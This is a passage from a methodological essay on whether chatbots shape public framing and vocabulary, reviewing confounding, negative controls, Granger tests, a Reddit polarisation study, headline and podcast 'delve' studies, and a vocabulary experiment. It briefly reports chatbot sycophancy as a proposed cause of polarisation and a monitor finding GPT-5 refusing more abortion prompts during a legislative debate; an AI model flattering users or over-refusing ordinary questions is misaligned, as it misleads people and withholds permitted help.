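Suppose the researcher obtains individual people's chatbot conversations and finds that those whose chatbot mentioned consent were more likely to write a letter about consent. This still wouldn't show that the chatbot influenced them. People who already cared about privacy may have asked "Can people record me without asking?", received an answer about consent because of how they phrased the question, and written the letter they would have written anyway.

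Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved a general result about this kind of case for friendships. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is influence that passes along those ties. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends and both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian (contagion), or they may have become friends because both like taking risks (homophily). Their jumps may also have had a common external cause, such as being on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapsed in 1940, when jumping was safer than staying.

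Suppose that an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave. If Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's past behaviour gives the researcher information about Joey's trait, and therefore about Ian's trait and later behaviour. Joey's behaviour then predicts Ian's even without contagion. Shalizi and Thomas showed that observational data can't separate the two explanations without measurements that capture the relevant trait or strong assumptions, and that assuming the variables are linearly related isn't enough.

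Shalizi and Thomas also tested a popular argument for contagion. In 2007, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported that obesity appeared to spread between friends. Part of their case was that people resembled the friends they named more than they resembled people who had named them. They argued that influence should be stronger in that direction, whereas a common cause should affect both people equally. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who had no influence on one another. People preferred to name friends with typical values of a hidden trait that also affected everyone's behaviour. In about 77 percent of 5,000 runs, the regression coefficients differed in the direction the contagion argument predicts, compared with the 50 percent expected if the asymmetry were a reliable test.

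The confusion can also hide real influence. In another simulation, people started with choices made by coin flips and then mostly copied their friends. Because similar people were friends, the choices became associated with personal traits that had no effect on those choices. Similarly, the consent framing might spread from a chatbot through a group of privacy campaigners. A researcher who attributed it to the campaigners' interest in privacy would miss the chatbot's contribution.

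Shared sources can produce matching framings even when people don't choose their chatbots or friends. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily from environmental confounding, which arises when connected people are exposed to the same things. The earbuds report is an environmental confounder. A study of chatbot users has to account for both, because privacy-minded people may ask different questions and be more likely to have read the report.

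### Checking the method where influence is impossible

One way to measure a method's bias is to apply it where there can't be any effect. Epidemiologists call this a negative control, and economists and political scientists use a closely related check called a placebo test. In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied standard methods for detecting contagion to data on between 4,300 and 5,400 American adolescents. A friend's acne appeared to multiply a person's odds of acne by 1.62, and a friend's headaches appeared to multiply the odds of headaches by 1.47. Each extra centimetre of a friend's height appeared to add roughly a fifth of a centimetre to a person's own height.

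Cohen-Cole and Fletcher described all three effects as significant, but the 95 percent confidence intervals for acne (0.91 to 2.89) and headaches (0.93 to 2.33) include 1, which would mean no effect. The result for height is the clearest, and also the most obviously absurd as contagion. When they adjusted for the adolescents' shared environment, all three effects shrank and none remained significant. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* reports that for acne and headaches this meant allowing for differences between schools, and it questions how far such a reanalysis of one dataset applies to others. The study shows that the method can indicate contagion where there is none, but it doesn't prove that obesity isn't contagious.

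Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, describe two conditions for a good control. It must either have no causal effect on the outcome or be unaffected by the supposed cause, and it must be subject to the same sources of bias as the relationship under study. For chatbots, a researcher could use a private model with similar training text and the same search tool. Because nobody outside the laboratory reads its answers, the private model can't have influenced the letters. If its framing matches the letters in 80 of 100 disputes, this suggests that the probability of a match without influence is about 0.8, so a match with a public chatbot is weak evidence of influence.

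This check can overstate or understate the chatbot's influence. The private model might search less well than the public chatbot and so reflect the coverage less accurately. In the regression example, the false coefficient was 1/3 for a chatbot with a noise variance of 1 and 2/3 for one with a noise variance of 0.25. A researcher who subtracted the private model's result from the public chatbot's would find an influence of 1/3 when the true figure was zero. The private model might also retrieve columns by writers who had taken the framing from a public chatbot. It would then match the letters partly because of real influence, which the researcher would mistake for a shared source.

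Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn against assuming that the bias is the same size in the control and the main analysis. They add that a control with no apparent effect doesn't rule out confounding, because opposing biases may have cancelled out or the sample may have been too small. An apparent effect in the control can come from something other than confounding, such as measurement error.

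With enough controls, researchers can estimate the typical size of the bias and how much it varies. Bots and colleagues describe a method that compares the main result with a distribution of control results instead of with zero. The study that introduced it used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another. If dozens of private models comparable to the public chatbot gave coefficients centred on 1/3, a public chatbot with a coefficient of 1/3 would be unremarkable. The same comparison would help a researcher who had searched 300 framings, who could search the private models' answers just as thoroughly and count the matches.

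A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong confounding would have to be to explain a result. *Sensitivity analysis for contagion effects in social networks* (VanderWeele, 2011) proposed this in response to criticisms of research on obesity and other apparent contagions. In the regression example without a control for coverage, a shared source alone produces a coefficient of $1/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the variance of the noise in the chatbots' framing. If $c$ is at least 1, this false coefficient is at most 1/2, so a coefficient of 0.7 in a large sample would indicate some influence. If $c$ could be as low as 0.25, a shared source alone could produce a coefficient of up to 0.8, so 0.7 would not establish any influence.

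Such a bound needs information from outside the regression, because Shalizi and Thomas showed that a linear model with a hidden trait can produce any standardised regression coefficient without contagion, given suitable values for the hidden relationships. A researcher could learn something about $c$ by giving a chatbot articles with a known mix of framings and checking how closely its answers reproduce that mix, although this wouldn't measure what the model had absorbed in training.

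## Does it help to show that the chatbot came first?

Since controlling for coverage doesn't remove a shared source, researchers often turn to timing. Suppose chatbots described the earbuds as a matter of consent in saved answers from Tuesday, and the first newspaper column to do so came out on Thursday. This is temporal precedence, meaning the framing appeared in chatbot output before it appeared, or spread, in public discourse.

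### What precedence rules out

Showing that the chatbots answered first rules out the public's text as an explanation of the match only if people wrote that text after the answer. A column published on Thursday can't have shaped an answer given on Tuesday, but earlier text could have. If ten people on a small forum had complained about consent on Monday and the chatbots found the thread, the public was still the source, even though the framing had not yet spread.

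Showing that the chatbot came first does not rule out a common source. The rights group could have published its report on Monday, and the chatbots could have retrieved it a day later, while the columnist had to wait for her weekly slot. The order does not rule out chance or pasted text either, since pasted text always appears after the answer it came from.

Showing that the chatbots came first may add very little evidence that they influenced the public framing. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a report within hours, so it could often come first without influencing anyone. If chatbots would come first in 90 percent of matching disputes even without any influence, the likelihood ratio for coming first is at most $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. Finding that they came second would be more informative, because it would mean that they did not introduce the framing to the public, although they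 could still have helped it spread.

### Granger causality

In 1969, the economist Clive Granger proposed a test of whether one series of measurements helps to predict another. Let $P_t$ be how much the public uses the consent framing on day $t$, and $C_t$ how much the chatbots use it. The researcher fits the regression

$$P_t=a+\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_iP_{t-i}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_iC_{t-i}+e_t,$$

where $k$ is the number of past days included and $e_t$ is noise. The $b$ terms predict today's public framing from its own recent past, and the $c$ terms add the chatbots' recent answers. If the $c$ terms improve the prediction by more than chance would, economists say that $C$ "Granger-causes" $P$. The name is misleading, since the test measures prediction and not causation. In 1977, Granger himself used the phrase "temporally related".

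A shared source that reaches the two sides at different speeds will pass this test. Let $S_t$ be how strongly the day's news favours the consent framing, and suppose that it is unpredictable from one day to the next. The chatbots reflect the news after one day and the public after three:

$$C_t=S_{t-1}+e^C_t,\qquad P_t=S_{t-3}+e^P_t.$$

The news and both noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1. The chatbots don't appear in the equation for the public, so they have no influence on it.

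The chatbots' answers from two days ago, $C_{t-2}=S_{t-3}+e^C_{t-2}$, contain the same day's news as the public's texts today. The two have a covariance of 1 and each has a variance of 2, so their correlation is 1/2. The chatbots' output therefore predicts a quarter of the variation in public framing two days ahead (R-squared = 0.25). The public's past predicts neither its own framing nor the chatbots', because each day's news is unrelated to the news before it. A researcher would find that the chatbots lead and the public follows. With 30 pairs of days, the correlation would be statistically significant about four times in five.

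Real influence could produce the same pattern. If each unit of chatbot framing caused half a unit of public framing two days later, and random noise with a variance of 1.5 supplied the rest, all the variances and correlations would be identical. More data would not help distinguish the two cases.

As in the earlier example without delays, controlling for news coverage removes the false effect only if the record of coverage is accurate. Here the record must also include the right days. If the regression includes only the last two days of coverage, the coefficient on the chatbots stays at 1/2, however accurate the record is.

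Real news stories run for several days, so controlling for the public's own past framings would remove some of the chatbots' apparent influence, but usually not all of it. The test can also miss real influence. A chatbot that gives nearly the same closed-book answer every day might steadily push people towards the consent framing, but the regression would have too little daily variation to detect this.

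### Why it is hard to know who was first

The *Oxford English Dictionary* prints the earliest example its editors have found for each sense of a word, but researchers keep finding earlier ones, which lexicographers call antedatings. The dictionary's earliest example of "OMG", now associated with text messaging, comes from a letter that a British admiral wrote to Winston Churchill in 1917. The earliest known use therefore establishes only the latest date at which a word could have begun.

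Framings are harder to trace than words because no single search term finds every instance of one. Suppose three people compared the recordings to litter before any chatbot did, and the researcher's archive holds a random fifth of what people write. A search of the archive will miss all three about half the time ($0.8^3\approx0.51$). If 20 people had made the comparison, it would miss them all only about 1 percent of the time. So the human origins of rare framings are the easiest to miss, even though those framings could provide the strongest evidence of influence.

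The record of what chatbots said is worse. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an August article for the Carnegie Endowment, Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out that most answers leave no public trace. Google's AI Overviews disappear when the user closes the page, as do ChatGPT's answers to people who haven't logged in. The companies control whatever histories remain. If nobody asked a chatbot a question last year, there is no way to find out now what it would have said then. Even on the same day, two people may get different answers to the same question, because chatbots vary their wording at random and increasingly tailor answers to information about the user.

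Metaxa and Engler call for systems that ask chatbots the same questions every day or week and store the answers. Their own project, AI Watchman, runs weekly queries on social issues and measures how often models refuse to respond. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), it draws its material from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages covering 421 topics. Its results suggest that GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication in September 2025, and that the refusal rate returned to normal a week later. A one-time audit would probably have missed this change.

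Refusal rates don't show how a chatbot framed the questions it did answer. Stored answers would let researchers check, but weekly records couldn't show a two-day lead like the one in the example above. A fixed list of topics would also leave out a new product such as the earbuds until somebody added it. If the records begin after the launch, the chatbots may have used a framing for weeks before their first recorded use, so the records would date it too late. Gaps in the human archive can likewise date human use too late, so a researcher with both problems can't tell whether the comparison makes the chatbots look too early or too late.

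### Launch dates

A chatbot's launch date is stronger evidence about timing because it is publicly recorded. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and nobody outside the company's testing could have taken a framing from it before then. ChatGPT also reached people discussing thousands of issues at once, so a researcher doesn't need to know when each framing first appeared. Researchers have used the launch to study podcast vocabulary. Outages and national bans provide similar dates, on which people lost access.

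Other events and seasonal changes can coincide with a chatbot's launch. To separate the launch's effect from theirs, researchers often use a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change across the launch date and subtracts the change in a comparison group that the launch didn't affect. The result measures the launch's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the launch.

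### A study of Reddit's largest political forum

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) applied this design to r/politics, Reddit's largest forum for political news and discussion. They compared September to November 2022 with the three months after ChatGPT's launch, and used the same months a year earlier as the control. The sample has 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 users, who had all commented between June and November 2021.

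They scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those in congressional speeches from 2021. "Gun violence" counted as a Democratic phrase and "gas prices" as a Republican one. Slant overlaps with framing, though the two are not the same. Republicans say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax" because the words suggest different views of who pays.

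Wang and colleagues classified authors as liberal if their average slant between June and November 2021 was below zero, and as conservative if it was above. The regression compares each author with themselves over time. The table shows its main results. A negative change means more liberal language.

| Change in slant after 30 November | Liberal authors | Neutral authors | Conservative authors |
|---|---|---|---|
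| Control year (2021–22) | +0.0029 | +0.0002 | −0.0029 |
| Launch year (2022–23) | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |
| Difference, attributed to ChatGPT | −0.0030 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT intensified polarisation, with liberals posting more liberal comments and conservatives more conservative ones. They note that a shift of 0.003 would move a median comment into the most partisan 30 percent on its side. So small a shift has this effect because most comments contain no scored phrases. Metaxa and Engler cite the study as finding that ChatGPT's release "resulted in increased ideological divisions".

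In the launch-year row, liberal authors' language barely changed after ChatGPT came out, and conservative authors' language became very slightly less conservative. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the control year, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the 2021 pattern rather than an absolute divergence. The result therefore depends on whether both groups would have moved towards the centre again in the winter of 2022 if ChatGPT had not existed.

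### Regression to the mean

There is good reason to think they would not have. The control year's autumn falls within the months that Wang and colleagues used to sort the authors. An author with no political leaning who joined several threads about gas prices that autumn would count as a conservative. By winter, the same author's language would probably be back to normal, and this regression to the mean would look like a move to the centre.

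In a simple model, an author's average slant is a stable leaning plus noise. If leanings vary between authors with variance $\tau^2$ around zero, single comments vary around their author's leaning with variance $\sigma^2$, and both are normally distributed, then an author who averages $x$ over $n$ comments can expect a later average of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\,x.$$

Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 100 times $\tau^2$. An author with 1,000 comments would keep about 91 percent of their apparent slant, but an author with 10 comments would keep only about 9 percent. The apparent move to the centre should therefore be largest among people who comment rarely and people who looked extreme when sorted.

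Both predictions hold. The estimated effects were −0.0082 and +0.0072 for the less active liberal and conservative authors, compared with −0.0022 and +0.0019 for the most active tenth. They were −0.0146 and +0.0112 for the most extreme third on each side, compared with −0.0007 and +0.0005 for the most centrist. In each of these groups, the change in the launch year was 0.0004 or less.

Noise in the slant measure makes the problem worse, and this measure appears to be very noisy. Wang and colleagues compared it with seven machine-learning measures of political leaning. All seven agreed with it more than chance would predict, but the best explained only about 0.1 percent of its variation.

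In the study's appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false launch dates as a placebo test. Moving the date back a year produced effects of +0.0033 for liberals and −0.0030 for conservatives, and moving it back six months produced +0.0036 and −0.0020. These effects are about as large as the main result but in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues take the reversed signs as evidence against an existing trend towards polarisation. But OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT on either date, so the method can produce an effect of this size without ChatGPT.

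If each test used the previous year as its control, as the main analysis did, the published coefficients give the change across five pairs of seasons. The months used for sorting are June to November 2021.

| Seasons compared | Position relative to the sorting months | Liberal authors | Conservative authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020 to winter 2020–21 | Both outside | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| Spring to summer 2021 | Moving in | −0.0033 | +0.0018 |
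| Autumn 2021 to winter 2021–22 | Moving out | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| Spring to summer 2022 | Both outside | +0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| Autumn 2022 to winter 2022–23 (ChatGPT's launch) | Both outside | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |

The two groups moved apart when the sorting months began and back together when those months ended. They hardly moved at other times, including when ChatGPT came out. Regression to the mean predicts this pattern. A habit of moderation each winter doesn't fit, because there is no sign of it in the winter of 2020–21.

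The appendix doesn't discuss this explanation, and its author-level analyses don't remove the problem, because they sort the authors the same way. When Wang and colleagues averaged each author's comments by month, which gives infrequent commenters more weight, the estimates doubled to −0.006 and +0.005, but the change in the control year also doubled.

*Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that a related practice, matching groups on their earlier outcomes, can create bias through regression to the mean. *A Quasi-Experimental Study of the Effects of Pre-Kindergarten Education on Pediatric Asthma* summarises findings that this bias grows when the groups' earlier outcomes differ more and when a person's past outcome predicts their next one less well. Wang and colleagues grouped authors by an earlier outcome that predicts later ones poorly, although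 they didn't match them.

A direct test would be to sort the authors by their comments from before June 2021 and leave those months out of every comparison. If the effect disappeared, regression to the mean would probably explain it. ChatGPT could still have had an effect if it pushed authors apart while the end of the election campaign drew them together.

### Was it sycophancy?

Wang and colleagues attribute the polarisation to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with the user. They estimated which comments people had written with AI help, and compared each reply with its author's average slant before the launch. Replies that looked AI-assisted moved further towards the slant of the post they answered. This happened in replies to both opponents and allies, but the effect was stronger among allies, so on balance it would increase polarisation.

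This explanation depends on identifying AI-assisted comments, which the study does poorly. Wang and colleagues used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 and counted the 30 percent of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted. On average, the detector gave comments only a 28.6 percent probability of being human, even though three of the study's four three-month periods came before ChatGPT existed.

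The comments labelled as AI-assisted were also longer. A longer reply is more likely to contain a partisan phrase, and in a thread about gun violence that phrase is likely to be "gun violence". So long replies could appear to agree with the original post without any help from a chatbot. The figure that supports the sycophancy explanation shows only comments from after ChatGPT's launch. If comments from 2021 with equally low "human" scores moved towards the original post just as much, ChatGPT could not be the reason.

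Wang and colleagues also argue that less active authors were the most likely to use ChatGPT, because their comments became about three words longer relative to the control year. Again, the change happened in the control year, when their comments became about three words shorter. In the launch year, their average length changed by less than a fifth of a word, and the detector rated their comments as slightly more human than before. Sorting can explain this too, because an author counted as liberal or conservative only if their comments contained scored phrases, which favours people who happened to write longer comments during those months.

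### Hostility and the midterm elections

The study's other main finding is that comments became less hostile and less toxic, and the control year doesn't account for this. Hostility scores, which average 0.504, fell by 0.0041 among liberals and 0.0045 among conservatives in the launch year, compared with only 0.0002 for each group in the control year.

However, the US midterm elections took place on 8 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Most of that autumn's comments were written during the campaign or just after it, while the winter comments came later. The control year had no national election. If people are more hostile during a campaign and calm down afterwards, the improvement would look like an effect of ChatGPT in this design.

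Wang and colleagues tested whether the election could be the cause instead by treating 8 November as the launch date. The effects were small, at −0.0009 for liberals and −0.0004 for conservatives. But the test measured slant rather than hostility. Its data also ended on 30 November, so it couldn't detect a slower return to normal over the winter.

Hostility also fell in comments that the detector classified as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments may have changed the forum's norms, which would mean that chatbots influenced people who never used them. The end of the campaign would also have affected everyone, whether or not they used ChatGPT.

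### News headlines after ChatGPT

In another study, *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, Brogly and McElroy (2025) took their placebo dates more seriously. They analysed about 451 million headlines and link captions from 26,212 news websites, collected between September 2016 and June 2023. They measured 175 features of each text, such as its numbers of pronouns and passive subjects, and averaged each feature by day.

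They then fitted what statisticians call an interrupted time series to each feature $Y$:

$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1T_t+\beta_2D_t+\beta_3P_t+e_t.$$

Here $T$ is the number of days since the start of the data, $D$ switches from 0 to 1 at the launch, and $P$ is the number of days since the launch. $\beta_2$ measures a sudden jump, and $\beta_3$ measures a lasting change in the trend. Brogly and McElroy looked for lasting changes after the launches of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

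As controls, Brogly and McElroy used the dates of earlier models that could hardly have affected the world's headlines. These included GPT-3, which few people used when it came out in 2020, and Gopher, a DeepMind model that the public never had access to. If a feature's trend also changed after one of these dates, they disregarded that feature.

Of the features that changed after ChatGPT or Copilot launched, 91 had also changed after an earlier model, and 13 had not. Another 44 showed no lasting change after either launch. Without the control dates, a researcher could have attributed more than 100 changes in how journalists write to chatbots.

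Even the remaining 13 features are weak evidence. If the tests on different dates were independent, then with 175 features and the usual 5 percent significance threshold, chance alone would produce roughly 8 to 15 features that changed after at least one of the two launches but after neither GPT-3 nor Gopher.

The tests are also less precise than they appear. Headlines on neighbouring days tend to resemble each other, so 708 days of data contain less information than 708 independent observations would. Brogly and McElroy didn't correct for this because of limits on time and computer memory. The lack of correction may explain why so many features seemed to change after the control dates. They also couldn't control for other events that affected the news. They conclude that ChatGPT and Copilot may have had only a limited effect on the style of headlines. They measured grammar and types of names,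 so they could have missed a shift from the access framing to the consent framing.

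## Did studies of "delve" and other chatbot words rule out a shared cause?

A chatbot's launch date is more informative when researchers know in advance what the chatbot would change. For vocabulary, they can first identify model-favoured words, which a model uses much more often than people do in comparable text. The best-known example is "delve". Researchers can then check whether people began saying those words in particular after the launch.

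A shared source is also a less likely explanation when researchers study word choice. A columnist who reads a report on the earbuds may write about consent because of it, but the report wouldn't be a reason to write "delve into" instead of "explore". Researchers still have to rule out three other explanations: "delve" may have been coming into fashion before ChatGPT, people may have published text pasted from a chatbot, or they may have started discussing subjects that call for different words.

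### Scoring words and building a control

The most thorough study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), used podcasts. Press coverage such as the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes an earlier version. The current version covers podcasts up to April 2026 and adds an experiment.

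Yakura and colleagues first gave each word a score. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to polish, improve or clarify scientific abstracts, then compared how many abstracts contained the word before and after. If $p$ is the share of edited abstracts that contain the word and $q$ is the share of originals, the score is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

"Delve" had the highest score, above 4, which means that editing multiplied the odds of finding the word in an abstract by more than 50. Both versions of an abstract describe the same research, so the score doesn't depend on a difference in topic.

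The next step was to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened to one case from a weighted average of cases that the event didn't affect. Here the cases are words. If $y_{jt}$ is how common comparison word $j$ was in month $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat{y}_t=\sum_j w_j\,y_{jt},\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1.$$

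The weights $w_j$ make the estimate follow "delve" as closely as possible over the six years before ChatGPT's launch. Yakura and colleagues left out the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because a speaker who switches to "delve" may say "explore" less often. They also left out words that the GPT models clearly overused or underused. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose earlier history most resembled that of "delve". Five of these make up most of the control: "arc" (24 percent), "dose" (20 percent), "convey" (16 percent), "trauma" (12 percent) and "Mars" (11 percent).

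These words have little in common with "delve" except how their use changed before the launch. The control therefore accounts for a steady earlier trend, but it could be wrong if something else affected the comparison words later. For example, people may have said "dose" less often as talk of Covid vaccines died down, which would lower the control and exaggerate the rise of "delve". This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because "delve" also rose in four alternative versions of the analysis, and its uncontrolled frequency per word spoken grew by a factor of about 1.5.

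### What happened in podcasts

Studying speech excludes most pasted text, but people also read scripts aloud. Yakura and colleagues therefore kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking and the speech sounded spontaneous. To judge spontaneity, they trained a classifier on 399 episodes that three people had rated by listening for fillers, hesitations and corrections. The classifier was about 90 percent accurate. These filters left 824,634 episodes, totaling 737,083 hours.

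The table shows how the share of episodes containing "delve" differed from the synthetic control, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after launch | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
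| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Broad sample of categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The clearest rise was in science and technology. To check whether it could be due to chance, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. None departed from its control as sharply as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. The sports podcasts showed no rise, but their interval is wide enough to include a 41 percent rise, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on sports podcasters.

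Use of "delve" later declined, and in the broad sample it fell below its expected level. The decline began around the time OpenAI made GPT-4o free and "delve" became known as a sign of AI writing. Newer models also used it less. When editing physics, mathematics and computer science abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380 and GPT-4o by about 40, while GPT-5 reduced them. A shared fashion could also explain the rise and fall, but only if it came and went at the right times. If people dropped the word because it sounded like ChatGPT, that was also an effect of ChatGPT.

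One word could be a coincidence, so Yakura and colleagues analysed 3,535 words. Of the 36 that ChatGPT preferred most, 28 rose relative to their controls after its launch. If rises and falls were equally likely and the words were independent, the chance of 28 or more rising would be less than 1 in 1,000. The trend for these 36 words sped up by an average of about 7 percent a year relative to their controls, compared with 3 percent for the top tenth of words and 1 percent for all of them. We would expect growth to increase with ChatGPT's preference if ChatGPT influenced word use, and removing "delve" barely changed the result.

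Yakura and colleagues also looked at words whose frequency had changed for other reasons. "Pandemic" and "vaccine" became less common after 2022, while "gpu" and "python" became more common as interest in machine learning grew. The technical words had middling scores, so they don't explain the rise in the words ChatGPT favoured.

### False launch dates

If use of the 36 words had been accelerating all along, treating an earlier date as the launch date should produce a similar effect. Yakura and colleagues tried 28 earlier dates, each at least 18 months before the real launch. The average acceleration was about 0.1 percent a year at these dates and about 8 percent at the real one.

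This placebo test is weaker than it looks, because Yakura and colleagues had fitted the synthetic controls to the same years. For each false date, they describe refitting only the regression that measures the change in trend. A control that follows a word closely until November 2022 will rarely drift from it before then, whether or not ChatGPT later has an effect. After the launch, even words that ChatGPT didn't favour drifted from their controls. Across all 3,535 words, the typical change in trend after the launch was 15 times as large as the typical trend before it. The 28 false-date tests also overlap heavily, so they aren't independent.

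Comparing words with one another avoids the first problem, because every word's controls had the same advantage before the launch. When Yakura and colleagues shuffled the scores among the words, groups of 36 rarely accelerated by more than about 3 percent a year, less than half the acceleration they actually observed. This comparison is the strongest part of their evidence from podcasts.

### A second podcast study

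In *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), Anderson, Galpin and Juzek drew a more cautious conclusion from a smaller sample. They compared episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts from before 2022 with the same number from after it, totaling 22.1 million words. They tracked 20 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots. Fourteen rose in use and six fell, and the weighted average rose by about 23 percent.

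The control words were 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". Their use rose by about 3 percent on average, which could easily be chance. Synonyms have an advantage over Yakura and colleagues' comparison words because they suit the same topics as the chatbot words. If podcasters had started talking more about investigations, "examine" should have risen too. But speakers may replace a synonym with a chatbot word, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

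"Delve" rose by 47 percent, close to the 44 percent that Yakura and colleagues found. But the increase was from about 31 uses to about 50, which isn't statistically significant. "Realm" and "crucial", two other words associated with chatbots, became significantly less common.

"Align" rose significantly, from 18.8 to 25.6 uses per million words, but Anderson and colleagues suspect this was because people were talking more about aligning AI with human values. News about AI would then be the shared cause. Their method limits how much any single common word can affect the average, so "align" can't account for most of the overall rise.

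The mix of podcasts may have affected the results more. Anderson and colleagues matched the number of episodes but not their length. Lex Fridman's interview podcast supplied about 21 percent of the words in the earlier period and 31 percent in the later one. Any words that he and his guests used unusually often would appear more common in the later period, even if nobody had changed how they spoke.

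Anderson and colleagues had also started from words whose use had already risen after ChatGPT's release, whereas Yakura and colleagues scored words by how GPT models edited text. A fashion that affected both writing and speech could therefore explain more of Anderson and colleagues' result than of Yakura and colleagues'. Anderson and colleagues left open whether chatbots caused the change, because they couldn't observe how people would have spoken without them. They wrote that a stronger claim would require following individual speakers over time and recording their exposure to AI-generated language.

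### Could scripted introductions explain the rise?

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that even conversational podcasts may contain scripted advertisements and questions. Yakura and colleagues' filter may miss these too, because it used the middle of each episode to classify speech as spontaneous or not. The recordings average about 54 minutes, so the transcripts evidently include introductions. An episode counts if anyone says "delve" once, so a host who asks ChatGPT for an introduction and reads out "today we delve into the science of sleep" would add an episode to the total.

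A few hosts reading out such introductions from pasted text could produce much of the rise in "delve". Before 2022, speakers in Anderson and colleagues' podcasts said the word about three times per million words. As a rough estimate, if a 54-minute episode has 9,000 words, about 3 episodes in 100 would contain it, and a 44 percent rise would need only about one more in 100. The later decline would fit this explanation too, since newer models use "delve" less. Researchers could test it by counting only words from the middle of each episode.

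Some podcasters may also have said "delve" while talking about chatbots. By May 2024, the end of the period 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, the word was well known as a ChatGPT habit, and a comment on Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* (2024) cites an April 2024 *Guardian* article about its origins. Talk about chatbots is less likely to explain the rise of "boast" or "meticulous", which attracted less attention.

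"Underscore" is evidence that speech and writing can change differently. It had the second-highest score in Yakura and colleagues' study. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), it appeared in about 3 percent of biomedical papers in 2022 and nearly 30 percent in 2025. But in Yakura and colleagues' podcasts, its use fell relative to its control. If scientists had started using the word themselves, its use in science podcasts should have risen somewhat. The rise in papers probably comes mostly from chatbots writing or editing them.

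### The experiment

Yakura and colleagues also tested directly whether a chatbot can change people's vocabulary. They had 496 participants play 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", the researchers randomly assigned the word that the chatbot would consistently use. After each round, participants described the picture aloud.

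Participants next spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles, then described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent of the time. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63 percent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

Random assignment rules out a shared source, because nothing participants had previously read or heard could determine which word their chatbot used. They also spoke their descriptions, so pasted text can't explain the result. The experiment is therefore much clearer evidence of influence than the podcasts are, though it only shows influence over a few minutes.

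The experiment doesn't show how much of that influence lasts in ordinary conversation. Participants were describing the new pictures for an imagined future player, so some may have reused the chatbot's words because they seemed to be the game's normal vocabulary. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot to keep using its assigned word even when a participant used the other one. The effect was similar in size to those in studies of conversations between people, so chatbots may not influence vocabulary more strongly than people do, although they talk to far more people than any one speaker can.

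### Were the words already rising?

Many words that chatbots favour were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The linguist Mark Liberman showed on Language Log that "delve" had been rising relative to "explore" in biomedical papers since 2009, and rising in a broader collection of American English since the 1940s. Word use often shifts over decades, even when the words aren't related to any event. But Liberman noted that the earlier trend doesn't explain why the share of biomedical papers containing "delve" rose almost 17-fold between 2022 and 2024.

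Words can also spread slowly at first and then rapidly, as Anderson and colleagues point out, giving "dude" and "touch base" as examples. A synthetic control can't predict this acceleration if the comparison words merely rose slowly over the same early years. But this pattern could explain Yakura and colleagues' results only if many words had sped up at about the same time, and those ChatGPT favoured most had grown fastest.

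A shared cause could exist if ChatGPT had learned to favour words that were already becoming fashionable, so it matters why models overuse them. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words in biomedical abstracts. ChatGPT used them far more often than people did in scientific papers, news and Wikipedia, so it doesn't seem to have just copied their frequency in its training text.

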